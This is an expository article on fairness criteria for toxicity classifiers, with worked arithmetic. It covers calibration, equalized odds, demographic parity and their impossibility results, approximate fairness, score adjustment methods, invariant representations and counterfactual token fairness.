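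Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argue that companies rarely used multicalibration because they had to list the groups in advance, the methods were slow, and the corrections could make predictions worse. Their own method needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains a series of small decision trees on those features and the current score to find where the score is wrong, corrects it, and repeats until the predictions stop improving on data held back for checking. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. It reduced expected calibration error for 86% of more than 120 models on one internal platform. These figures show that the method is practical at scale, but they don't measure how much any particular social group gained.

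### Language models

Calibration also matters for language models, because platforms now use them as moderators. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If comments in some dialects are harder for a model to judge, its confidence may be least reliable on those comments. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration across groups of prompts and responses to estimates of whether a model's answer is correct. Its example of a group is a topic such as medicine, but the same mathematics would apply to groups of people.

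In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) compared calibration by gender in six open-weight models, looking at how confidently each one chose "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations. They calculated the calibration error separately for male and female predictions, then averaged the two. This average is meant to reveal gender disparity, but it can hide it. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same average, 0.111 and 0.107, but Llama's errors were 0.112 for male pronouns and 0.109 for female ones, while Qwen's were 0.052 and 0.162.

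The direction of a gap could also change from one dataset to another. Gemma-2-9B had the larger error for male pronouns on two datasets and for female pronouns on the third. The "correct" answer in these tests was the pronoun that human annotators judged more stereotypical for the sentence, so a perfectly calibrated model's confidence would accurately track human stereotypes.

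## Why the criteria contradict one another

All the rates that these criteria compare come from the same four-cell table, so fixing some of them determines others. When base rates differ, very little can satisfy two of the criteria at once:

| Criteria required together | What satisfies both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | Only a classifier whose flags are all correct, or all wrong |
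| Calibration within groups and equalized odds | Only a score that predicts perfectly |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only an output that is unrelated to the label |
| Demographic parity and calibration within groups | Nothing |

For scores, equalized odds here means separation, and demographic parity means that every group has the same score distribution. All of the criteria can hold at once if the groups have equal base rates.

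### The arithmetic of flags

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict for flags from one equation. The equation applies to N comments with base rate p. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct.

- There are pN toxic comments, and the classifier catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
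- For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N benign comments.

N cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first term, p/(1 − p), is the number of toxic comments for each benign one. It depends only on the base rate, so a classifier cannot change it.

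Suppose a classifier catches 70% of toxic comments and 80% of its flags are correct, whichever group a comment mentions. It screens 10,000 comments about gay people, of which 28.38% are toxic, the base rate for such comments in Civil Comments. It also screens 10,000 comments about a hypothetical second group, say nurses, of which 8% are toxic, the base rate for the whole dataset.

| | About nurses | About gay people |
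|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 800 | 2,838 |
| Correct flags (70% of toxic comments) | 560 | 1,987 |
| Wrong flags (one for every four correct) | 140 | 497 |
| Benign comments | 9,200 | 7,162 |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 6.9% |

The classifier flags benign comments about gay people at 4.6 times the rate for the other group, even though it catches the same share of toxic comments in both groups and its flags are equally reliable. More of the comments about gay people are toxic, so it makes more correct flags on them. Since it makes one wrong flag for every four correct ones in both groups, it also makes more wrong flags on comments about gay people, and fewer of those comments are benign.

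Suppose the classifier satisfies equalized odds instead, catching 70% of toxic comments and wrongly flagging 2% of benign ones for both groups. On the comments about nurses it makes 560 correct flags and 184 wrong ones, so 75% of its flags are correct. On the comments about gay people it makes 1,987 correct flags and 143 wrong ones, so 93% are correct. A moderator who knew this would have reason to check the flags on comments about nurses more carefully.

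A platform could also keep PPV and the false positive rate equal across groups and let the false negative rate vary. Starting from the table above, it could randomly discard 78% of its flags on comments about gay people. The remaining flags would be as reliable as before, and the false positive rate would fall from 6.9% to 1.5%. But the platform would then miss 85% of the toxic comments about gay people, compared with 30% of those about nurses.

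Predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold if the classifier never flags a benign comment. Suppose a filter flags only a few phrases that never occur in benign comments. Its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero for every group. If it also catches the same share of each group's toxic comments, it satisfies both criteria, however much abuse it misses. Matsui Smola and Smola identify one other exception, a useless classifier that catches no toxic comments.

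Even the filter fails if unflagged comments must also be equally likely to be toxic for every group. If it misses 30% of toxic comments in both groups, 2.5% of the unflagged comments about nurses are toxic, compared with 10.6% of those about gay people.

Chouldechova applied the equation to COMPAS, whose flags were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants at every cutoff of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. Because the groups' base rates differed (51% and 39%), their error rates had to differ at each of those cutoffs.

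That does not make the whole difference inevitable. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The equation splits this ratio into three factors: 1.6 from the base rates, 1.4 because the program caught a larger share of Black reoffenders, and 0.85 because its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants. If the program had caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, with flags as reliable as before, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

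Unequal error rates matter most when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged people one fixed penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who did nothing wrong, the difference in average penalty between groups then equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference in false positive rates. Suppose a platform suspends a user for ten days for each flagged comment. With the rates in the table, a benign comment about nurses leads to an average suspension of 0.15 days, and a benign comment about gay people leads to an average of 0.69 days.

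### The same conflict for scores

Giving moderators scores instead of flags does not avoid the problem, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions: scores must be calibrated within each group, toxic comments must have the same average score in every group, and so must benign comments. The last two conditions are weaker than separation. Even so, when base rates differ, only a score that predicts perfectly meets all three.

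The proof begins with the fact that a calibrated score's average equals the base rate. Suppose that a classifier uses only three scores:

| Score | About gay people | Of these, toxic | About nurses | Of these, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 940 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 220 | 110 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 144 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 1,000 | 80 |

The scores are calibrated for both groups. Among comments scored 0.8, for example, 144 of the 180 about gay people are toxic, as are 8 of the 10 about nurses. The scores of those 180 comments add up to 180 × 0.8 = 144, the number of toxic comments among them. The same is true of every other score, so the scores in each group add up to its number of toxic comments. Dividing by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its share of toxic comments, which is 0.284 for comments about gay people and 0.08 for comments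 about nurses. This holds for any calibrated score, however many values it takes.

Next, write m1 for the average score of a group's toxic comments and m0 for the average score of its benign ones. A share p of the comments is toxic, so the group's average score is p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0. Since this average must equal p:

p = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0

which rearranges to:

m0 = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m1)

On average, toxic comments score 1 − m1 below 1, and benign comments score m0 above 0. These two gaps are the score equivalents of the false negative and false positive rates, and the same ratio p/(1 − p) connects them.

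Finally, suppose that both groups have the same m1 and the same m0. The ratio p/(1 − p) is 0.397 for gay people and 0.087 for nurses, so 0.397 × (1 − m1) must equal 0.087 × (1 − m1). This is true only if m1 = 1, which makes m0 = 0. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, every toxic comment must score exactly 1 and every benign comment exactly 0.

The classifier in the table is far from perfect, so its average scores must differ between the two groups. Benign comments average 0.16 when they are about gay people and 0.06 when they are about nurses. For toxic comments, the averages are 0.60 and 0.27. Both benign and toxic comments therefore score higher when they are about gay people, although a given score carries the same chance of toxicity for both groups.

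Pleiss and colleagues illustrate the proof with a graph that has m0 on the horizontal axis and 1 − m1 on the vertical axis. Every calibrated score for a group lies on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p, which is 2.5 for gay people and 11.5 for nurses. The perfect score is at the origin, and the score that gives every comment the group's base rate is at the far end of the line. Two lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, so the two groups can have the same m0 and m1 only if the score is perfect for both.

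The proof applies whether a program or a human moderator produces the scores, and whether or not the scorer takes account of the group. Kleinberg and colleagues even allow the scorer to know the exact chance of a positive label for every combination of features it can observe. Perfect prediction requires all of those chances to be 0 or 1, which is rarely true for text because the same words can be abuse from a stranger and a joke between friends.

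Weakening calibration does not help much either. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount, Rush Stewart and colleagues showed in 2024 that the conflict remains even if a score's average may miss the base rate, as long as it does so by the same amount in every group, for example by being 5 points too high for everyone. Sufficiency, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same probability of toxicity in every group, also conflicts with separation. A single function converts such scores into calibrated ones for all groups. If toxic comments had the same distribution of scores in both groups before the conversion, they still do afterwards, and the same is true of benign comments. The proof for calibrated scores therefore applies to the converted scores.

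### Why demographic parity conflicts with both

A classifier's flagging rate combines its correct and wrong flags. If TPR is the true positive rate, then:

flagging rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, so subtracting one group's flagging rate from the other's leaves:

difference in flagging rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, so the classifier flags benign comments at the same rate as toxic ones.

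Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with an invented bank that shortlists mortgage applicants. It has 2,000 applicants who are new to the workforce, of whom 10% would repay on time, and 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 33% would. They compare three ways of choosing:

| Share shortlisted | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
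|---|---|---|---|
| New workers who would repay | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Experienced workers who would repay | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| New workers who would not repay | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| Experienced workers who would not repay | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| All new workers | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| All experienced workers | 30% | 43% | 30% |

Rule A satisfies both criteria but does no better than choosing at random. Rule B satisfies equalized odds but favours experienced workers overall. Rule C satisfies demographic parity, but new workers who would not repay are 2.6 times as likely to reach the shortlist as experienced workers who would not repay.

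Bargh and colleagues point out that Dutch auditors often check demographic parity because they lack reliable labels. Such an auditor would find nothing wrong with rule C. The researchers recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity.

The same argument applies to scores at every threshold. If the two groups have different proportions of toxic comments, but the same distribution of scores overall, the same distribution among toxic comments, and the same distribution among benign comments, then toxic and benign comments must also have the same distribution as each other, so the score contains no information about the label.

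Demographic parity and calibration also conflict when base rates differ. A calibrated score averages to each group's base rate, which is 0.284 for comments about gay people and 0.08 for comments about nurses. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average, so a calibrated score cannot satisfy it. Even a perfect score violates parity, because it gives a score of 1 to 28.4% of one group and 8% of the other. A constant score satisfies parity but cannot be calibrated for both groups, because no single number equals both base rates.

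This proof concerns the whole distribution of scores, but a platform that uses one threshold may care only about which comments are flagged. The two criteria can both hold at a single threshold. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 comments about each group score 0.6, while the rest score 0.24 if they mention gay people and 0.009 if they mention nurses. These scores are calibrated, apart from rounding, and a threshold of 0.5 flags 12% of each group. But a threshold of 0.2 would flag every comment about gay people and only 12% of those about nurses.

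Demographic parity and predictive parity can also hold together. In the earlier example, a system with a perfect ranking flagged 8% of each group. Every flag was correct, but the system missed most of the toxic comments about gay people.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that each text has one label that counts as correct, and that every group has some toxic and some benign comments. They also assume that the criteria must hold exactly, so a platform that tolerates small differences has somewhat more room to satisfy them together.

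The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds depends on there being only two labels. Suppose comments can be benign, insults or threats. The shares are 80%, 10% and 10% in one group, and 80%, 15% and 5% in the other. A classifier that flags 5% of benign comments and 80% of both insults and threats satisfies equalized odds. It also flags 20% of each group's comments, so it satisfies demographic parity while remaining informative. This works because the classifier treats insults and threats alike, and the groups differ only in their proportions of insults and threats, not in the combined total.

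When base rates are equal, a classifier can meet the criteria together, but it won't necessarily do so. If 20% of the comments about each of two groups are toxic, a classifier might predict perfectly for one group and give every comment about the other a score of 0.2. Its scores are calibrated for both groups, but benign comments average 0 in one group and 0.2 in the other.

The conflict is small when the groups have similar base rates. In Civil Comments, 15.03% of comments mentioning men and 13.68% of those mentioning women are toxic. If 80% of a classifier's flags are correct and it catches 70% of toxic comments in both groups, its false positive rates are 3.1% for comments mentioning men and 2.8% for those mentioning women.

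### Why a better classifier does not settle it

Suppose that developers improve the classifier until 95% of its flags are correct and it catches 90% of toxic comments, for both groups. By Chouldechova's equation, the false positive rate falls from 1.5% to 0.4% for comments about nurses and from 6.9% to 1.9% for comments about gay people. The gap shrinks from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5, so it affects fewer people. The ratio between the two rates stays at 4.6 as long as the classifier makes any wrong flags, because it depends only on the base rates.

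Calibrated scores behave similarly. Matsui Smola and Smola derive an equation for the gaps between two groups' average scores. Applied to gay people and nurses, it becomes:

0.08 × (gap for toxic comments) + 0.92 × (gap for benign comments) = 0.204 × (1 − m1 + m0)

The weights on the left are the shares of toxic and benign comments about nurses, 0.204 is the difference in base rates, and m1 and m0 are the averages for comments about gay people. In the three-score example, the gaps are 0.34 and 0.09, and both sides equal 0.113. Since the base rates are fixed, halving the left side requires halving 1 − m1 + m0, which measures the classifier's errors.

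More training data can bring a classifier closer to the best score that the text allows, but Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to that score too. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to move classifiers toward calibration rather than separation, so more data may not remove the gap in error rates.

Better prediction worsens the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. If a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones in both groups, its flagging rates for gay people and nurses differ by 15.3 percentage points. If it improves to 95% and 1%, the difference grows to 19.2 points, and for a perfect classifier it would be 20.4, the full difference in base rates. Better prediction does not affect the conflict between demographic parity and calibration, because a calibrated classifier's average scores for the two groups differ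 by 20.4 points however accurate it is. Only a change in the base rates would narrow that gap, and base rates depend on what people write and how raters label it.

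## How far the conflict can be reduced

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few platforms need it. A platform might accept false positive rates of 3% for one group and 4% for another. Researchers have worked out how much such tolerance reduces the conflict, and have looked for parts of the criteria that can all be met exactly.

### Tolerating small gaps

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. It allows each of their three conditions to fail by a small proportion ε. If ε is 0.01, for example, benign comments may score up to 1% higher on average in one group than in the other. Define:

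f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

If the conditions hold within ε, either the groups' base rates differ by at most f(ε), or toxic comments have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group.

With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105. The base rates for comments about gay people and nurses, 28.4% and 8%, differ by more than that, so toxic comments about each group would need an average score of at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is 0.318, which exceeds the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer constrains the classifier.

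The arithmetic still does, because the theorem's bound is loose. If scores are exactly calibrated and the averages may differ by up to 5%, toxic comments about nurses must average at least 0.94 and those about gay people at least 0.99. A proportional tolerance is strict when the numbers are small. If benign comments about nurses average 0.06, those about gay people may average at most 0.063. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points instead, toxic comments about gay people would need to average only 0.82, still well above the 0.60 in the earlier three-score example.

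Bell, Bynum and colleagues are much more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), which measures tolerance in percentage points. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and share of correct flags that two groups could have, in one-point steps and across many pairs of base rates. When the groups' rates had to match exactly, 3,640 combinations were possible, compared with 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. At a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained for base rates less than 20 points apart, especially if both were near 50%.

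Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and the American census, for selections of people that kept all three gaps small. They found one, for at least one size of selection, in 29 of 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race. One of the three failures, on a German exam in Ukraine, had base rates of 26.97% for rural students and 8.57% for urban ones, close to those in the toxicity example. A slightly larger difference, 20.6 points between racial groups in data on commuting times, was easier to accommodate because the base rates were nearer 50%. The search assumed that at least 30% of each selection would be wrong, and fewer errors generally made it easier to keep the gaps small. They conclude that a 5-point tolerance can accommodate base rates up to 10 points apart, and sometimes 20, but are unsure how far this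 generalises.

Bell and colleagues leave open whether a classifier could learn to make a suitable selection from the features. Their search program chose people directly, with access to the correct answers. They reason that if a suitable selection exists, so does a model that makes it, but that model might be only a list of which records to pick.

A 5-point tolerance is also lax for moderation, where false positive rates are low. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of toxic comments in both groups, and 78% of its flags on comments about nurses are correct, compared with 82% on comments about gay people. Chouldechova's equation gives false positive rates of 1.7% for nurses and 6.1% for gay people. Every gap is under 5 points, so the classifier passes, yet it flags benign comments about gay people roughly 3.5 times as often as benign comments about nurses.

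### Equalising one kind of error

Pleiss and colleagues keep calibration exact and equalise only one kind of error. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives toxic comments an average score of 0.80 when they are about gay people and 0.70 when they are about nurses. The generalised false-negative rate is the gap between that average and 1, so it is 0.20 for comments about gay people and 0.30 for comments about nurses.

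If nobody can improve the scores for nurses, the only way to equalise the miss costs is to raise the one for gay people to 0.30. The method does this by picking comments about gay people at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate, 0.2838. The scores stay calibrated, because about 28.38% of a random selection will be toxic. A system that gave every comment this score would have a miss cost of 1 − 0.2838 = 0.7162, so the share to replace is:

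(0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.7162 − 0.20) = 0.19

Out of 1,000 comments about gay people, about 194 lose their original score, and about 55 of those are toxic.

| Average score | About nurses | About gay people, before | About gay people, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Benign comments | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The miss costs now match, but only because the classifier has become worse for gay people, with no improvement for nurses. A threat that scored 0.95 may drop to 0.28 and escape the moderators, while a harmless remark that scored 0.02 may rise to 0.28. The gap between the two groups' average scores for benign comments has also grown, from 5 points to 9.

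Pleiss and colleagues raise these objections themselves. They also prove that if the scores must be calibrated and the original scores cannot be improved, any other method of equalising the cost produces at least as many errors. Another method might spread the harm less arbitrarily than a coin toss does. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) also identifies cases in which other constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

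Equalising false alarms, which matter more to authors, would be even harder in this example. The average score of benign comments about nurses would have to rise from 0.026 to 0.079. Replacing the score of every comment about nurses with the group's base rate would raise that average only to 0.08, so the method would have to replace 99% of the scores. If the classifier were slightly less accurate on comments about gay people, even replacing all the scores for nurses would not be enough.

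Pleiss and colleagues met this obstacle with COMPAS. To match the false alarm rate for white defendants to the rate for Black defendants, they would have had to give white defendants scores that were worse than assigning each of them the base rate. In an income dataset, they could equalise misses between men and women, but the gap in false alarms grew. The adjustment did little harm only in a study of heart disease, because the two age groups already had nearly equal weighted error rates when a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both. For COMPAS, they thought the most useful change would be better data or features for predicting Black defendants' behaviour.

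### Separating the score from the decision

The conflict arises when the same output must be calibrated within each group and have equal error rates across groups. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) instead requires calibration of the scores and equal error rates for the flags produced by applying a single threshold to those scores.

To see how this can work, take the earlier classifier that satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 2% for both groups. Sort each group's comments into a flagged pile and an unflagged one, and give every comment a score equal to the toxic share of its own pile:

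| Score given to | About nurses | About gay people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged comments | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Unflagged comments | 0.03 | 0.11 |

These scores are calibrated by construction, and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the original flags with their equal error rates. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which concerns average scores, because benign comments still average 0.12 when they are about gay people and 0.04 when they are about nurses. It also doesn't contradict Chouldechova's result, because flags are still more reliable for one group than for the other.

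The approach works only if, in every group, the toxic share of flagged comments is at least as high as the threshold and the toxic share of unflagged comments is below it. Reich and Vijaykumar turn this into two conditions on the common error rates. For a threshold c, with p_low and p_high as the lower and higher base rates:

TPR/FPR ≥ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p_low)/p_low

(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR) > (1 − c)/c × p_high/(1 − p_high)

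In the example, with a threshold of 0.5, the first condition holds because 35 is greater than 11.5, and the second holds because 3.3 is greater than 0.4. If the platform acted only on scores above 0.9, the first condition would fail, because flags on comments about nurses are not reliable enough. To meet it while still catching 70% of toxic comments, the classifier would have to reduce its false positive rate from 2% to below 0.7%. The classifier must also be able to achieve the error rates for both groups, so the group on which it performs worse sets the limit. More informative data makes the conditions easier to meet.

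A score with only two values per group discards most of the classifier's information. Reich and Vijaykumar therefore search for the most accurate calibrated scores that still produce the chosen error rates, which involves changing some scores at random. On COMPAS, with a threshold of 0.54, they eliminated the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues could not equalise even one type of error on COMPAS because they measured errors by average scores, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar count wrong decisions.

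In a second test, they predicted from survey data whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities, and imagined a lender who approves only those likely to pay. They aimed for equal true positive rates, which here means that people who would pay have the same chance of a loan whatever their education:

| Method | More educated people who would pay | Less educated people who would pay | Lender's loss |
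|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% approved | 66.1% approved | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, with equal true positive rates | 72.7% approved | 72.7% approved | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features removed | 60.3% approved | 51.8% approved | 0.591 |

Requiring calibration as well as equal true positive rates did not increase the lender's loss. Removing the sensitive features, a common way of trying to be fair, was worse for the lender and for both groups of applicants.

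For a platform, the main limitation is that the equality holds only near the chosen threshold. If the platform in the earlier example raised its threshold to 0.8, it would still flag the same comments about gay people but none about nurses. If its moderators reviewed the flagged comments from the highest score down, they would see every one about gay people before any about nurses.

### Removing group information from the model

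Other researchers try to make the classifier unable to tell the groups apart. A neural network converts a text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then calculates a score from that list. These researchers reason that if the representation contains no information about the group, the score cannot depend on the group.

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach leads back to the same choices. If training gives the representations the same distribution in every group, every score or flag calculated from them also has the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. If training matches the distributions across groups only among comments with the same label, the scores satisfy equalized odds. Each version therefore conflicts with the same criteria as the fairness definition it satisfies.

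It also has the same drawbacks. Under demographic parity, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. For gay people and nurses, that difference is 20.4 points, which matches the 204 mistakes in 2,000 comments that would remain even with a perfect ranking.

Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on five datasets of records and two chest X-ray tasks. They report that most well-known methods failed to remove the group information, so they used one that succeeded. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, the results were:

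| | Ordinary training | Same distribution in every group | Same distribution within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in rates of positive predictions | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gap in calibration | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Chance that a positive case outscores a negative one | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Each version nearly met the criterion it implies, but both made calibration much worse. Matching the overall distributions also increased the gap in error rates.

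Matching within each label still holds when the base rates change, provided that the toxic and benign comments themselves stay the same. But it can hide differences that matter. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. Matching the groups then forces the model to represent severe cases in one group like milder cases in the other. Something similar could happen if toxic comments about one group were mostly threats and those about another were mostly mild insults.

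They also dispute the premise that a model is unfair if the group can be inferred from its representation. A toxicity classifier might represent only how insulting a comment is. If comments about gay people contained more insults than comments about nurses, one could still guess the group from the representation better than chance. Preventing this would require removing information about insults.

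Partial removal preserves some useful information, and Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how much. For flags, their bound is:

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in flagging rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ difference in base rates

A classifier that catches 70% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of benign ones must therefore have gaps between gay people and nurses that add up to at least 13.9 points. If the platform tolerated a total of only 5 points, the true positive rate could exceed the false positive rate by at most 24.5 points, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of benign comments could catch no more than 26.5% of toxic ones. A small tolerance thus does much less to reconcile demographic parity with equalized odds than it did for the criteria Bell and colleagues studied.

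### Why no checklist covers every difference

Testing a system against a longer list of criteria cannot settle the matter, because no finite list can rule out every difference between two groups. This is the main result of Matsui Smola and Smola, who call it the Pokémon theorem after the game's slogan about catching them all.

Their argument is geometric. Each comment has many measurable properties, such as its length, whether it contains a certain word and whether the classifier flags it. The averages of these properties over one group's comments give a point in a space with one dimension for each property. The other group's averages give a second point, and the arrow between the two points represents the difference between the groups. A criterion such as demographic parity compares only one average, so it depends only on how far the arrow extends in one direction. The criterion holds if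 the arrow is perpendicular to that direction.

A balloon directly above a house differs from it in position only by height, so checking north–south and east–west reveals no difference. In ordinary space, a third check, of height, would reveal it. The space in the theorem has infinitely many dimensions, so an arrow can be perpendicular to every direction on a list, however many the list covers. If the groups' comments differ at all, the arrow has some length, and a criterion that measured along it would fail.

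The same reasoning applies to error rates when comparing only the benign comments, or only the toxic ones. A classifier might have equal false positive rates across groups at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 but unequal ones at 0.6. Checking 0.6 as well would still leave 0.55 unchecked. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when the base rates are equal.

In practice, a few well-chosen criteria may cover most of the difference. Matsui Smola and Smola show that adding the best available criteria to a list shrinks the largest difference it can miss. In the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria. Text would probably need many more, since comments can differ in far more ways than defendants' records.

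Matsui Smola and Smola call whatever remains "residual unfairness", but much of it may have nothing to do with fairness. For example, comments about nurses presumably mention hospitals more often than comments about gay people do. In the theorem's terms, this difference would violate a criterion requiring equal mentions of hospitals, but it wrongs nobody. The theorem establishes that some difference will escape any finite list, but not whether that difference harms anyone.

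A finite list of criteria can be enough once people decide which differences matter. Matsui Smola and Smola note that if only a fixed number of features count, the same number of criteria can check them all. For a system that either flags a comment or leaves it up, the base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate determine every proportion in a group's four-cell table. Comparing these three rates between two groups would therefore reveal any difference in those proportions, though not its cause.

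## Treating a sentence the same whichever group it names

Error rates cannot show whether a classifier flagged a comment because it contained the word "gay" or because it contained an insult. A more direct test is to replace "gay" with "straight", leave the rest of the comment unchanged, and see whether the score changes. This test reflects a different idea of fairness, based on how a system treats each case rather than how its errors are distributed across groups.

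### From similar people to swapped words

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, stated the principle of individual fairness, that a system should treat similar people similarly. It needs a distance d(x, y) between any two people, near 0 if they are alike in everything that matters to the decision and near 1 if they are very different. If M(x) stands for the probabilities of the possible decisions about x, the requirement is:

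difference between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

Under this definition, if two comments are 0.1 apart and the system flags one with a probability of 30%, it must flag the other with a probability between 20% and 40%.

The definition does not specify how to measure the distance. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to challenge, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. They also proved that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the groups as a whole are close together by that measure.

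Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead compare each person with an imagined version of the same person. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

P(prediction if group were a | x, a) = P(prediction if group were b | x, a)

Here x is what the system knows about someone who actually belongs to group a. Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what influences what. One infers the person's hidden background from x, changes the group, and recalculates everything that the group affects.

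"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race, so ignoring the group can create the unfairness it was meant to prevent. An insurer that knows both colour and race can work out how much of the preference for red reflects aggression, and in a simple linear model its prices are counterfactually fair.

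Kusner and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity. If group membership is a cause of the outcome, they argue, a fair system should instead predict something related to the outcome that group membership does not affect. The groups then have the same base rate, and the conflict disappears. This is hard to apply to moderation. Much of the abuse aimed at gay people exists because they are gay, so a system that ignored everything group membership affects would no longer be predicting toxicity.

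Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, adapted the idea to text with a much simpler change: they swap the identity term and leave every other word as it is. Counterfactual token fairness requires the score f to stay within a small tolerance ε for every swapped copy x′ of a comment x:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the differences over the swapped copies:

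swap gap of x = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Their ordinary toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" with "straight" lowered the score to 0.02, while "Muslim" gave 0.46, "Jewish" 0.28 and "Christian" 0.04. These four scores differ from the original by 0.96, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.94, and the average difference, 0.78, is the sentence's swap gap. The gap for a dataset is the average over its comments.

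### When the swap changes the meaning

A toxicity score of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" is clearly wrong, but changing the group in a sentence can change whether it is an insult. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is a common insult while "That's so straight" is not, and they call such pairs asymmetric. Suppose a classifier scores "That's so gay" 0.8 and "That's so straight" 0.1. Making the scores equal means either missing the insult or flagging the harmless remark. A method that averages over many identity terms will tend to miss the insult, because most of the swapped sentences are harmless. Gay people then lose protection from abuse without any other group gaining protection.

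Stereotypes cause the same problem. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, discuss a sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. It stays hateful if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but makes little sense with "women". A benign reference to "black power" may also become toxic if "white" replaces "black".

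If two sentences differ only in the group they name but have different correct labels, a classifier that labels both correctly violates counterfactual token fairness. Demographic parity has a similar defect, since a perfectly accurate classifier violates it when base rates differ between groups. Evaluators can exempt asymmetric pairs from the test, but someone must decide which pairs are asymmetric, much as someone must choose the distance measure in individual fairness.

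### Why equalized odds is a separate requirement

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and fail the swap test completely, or do the reverse. Garg and colleagues show this with groups that appear in entirely different contexts. In such a dataset, every comment about gay people might concern weddings and every comment about Muslims might concern mosques, with both toxic and benign comments about each group.

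One classifier labels all of these comments correctly, so it satisfies equalized odds. But replacing "gay" with "Muslim" in a comment about weddings, or "Muslim" with "gay" in one about mosques, always reverses its decision. The error rates do not reveal this, because the dataset contains none of the altered comments.

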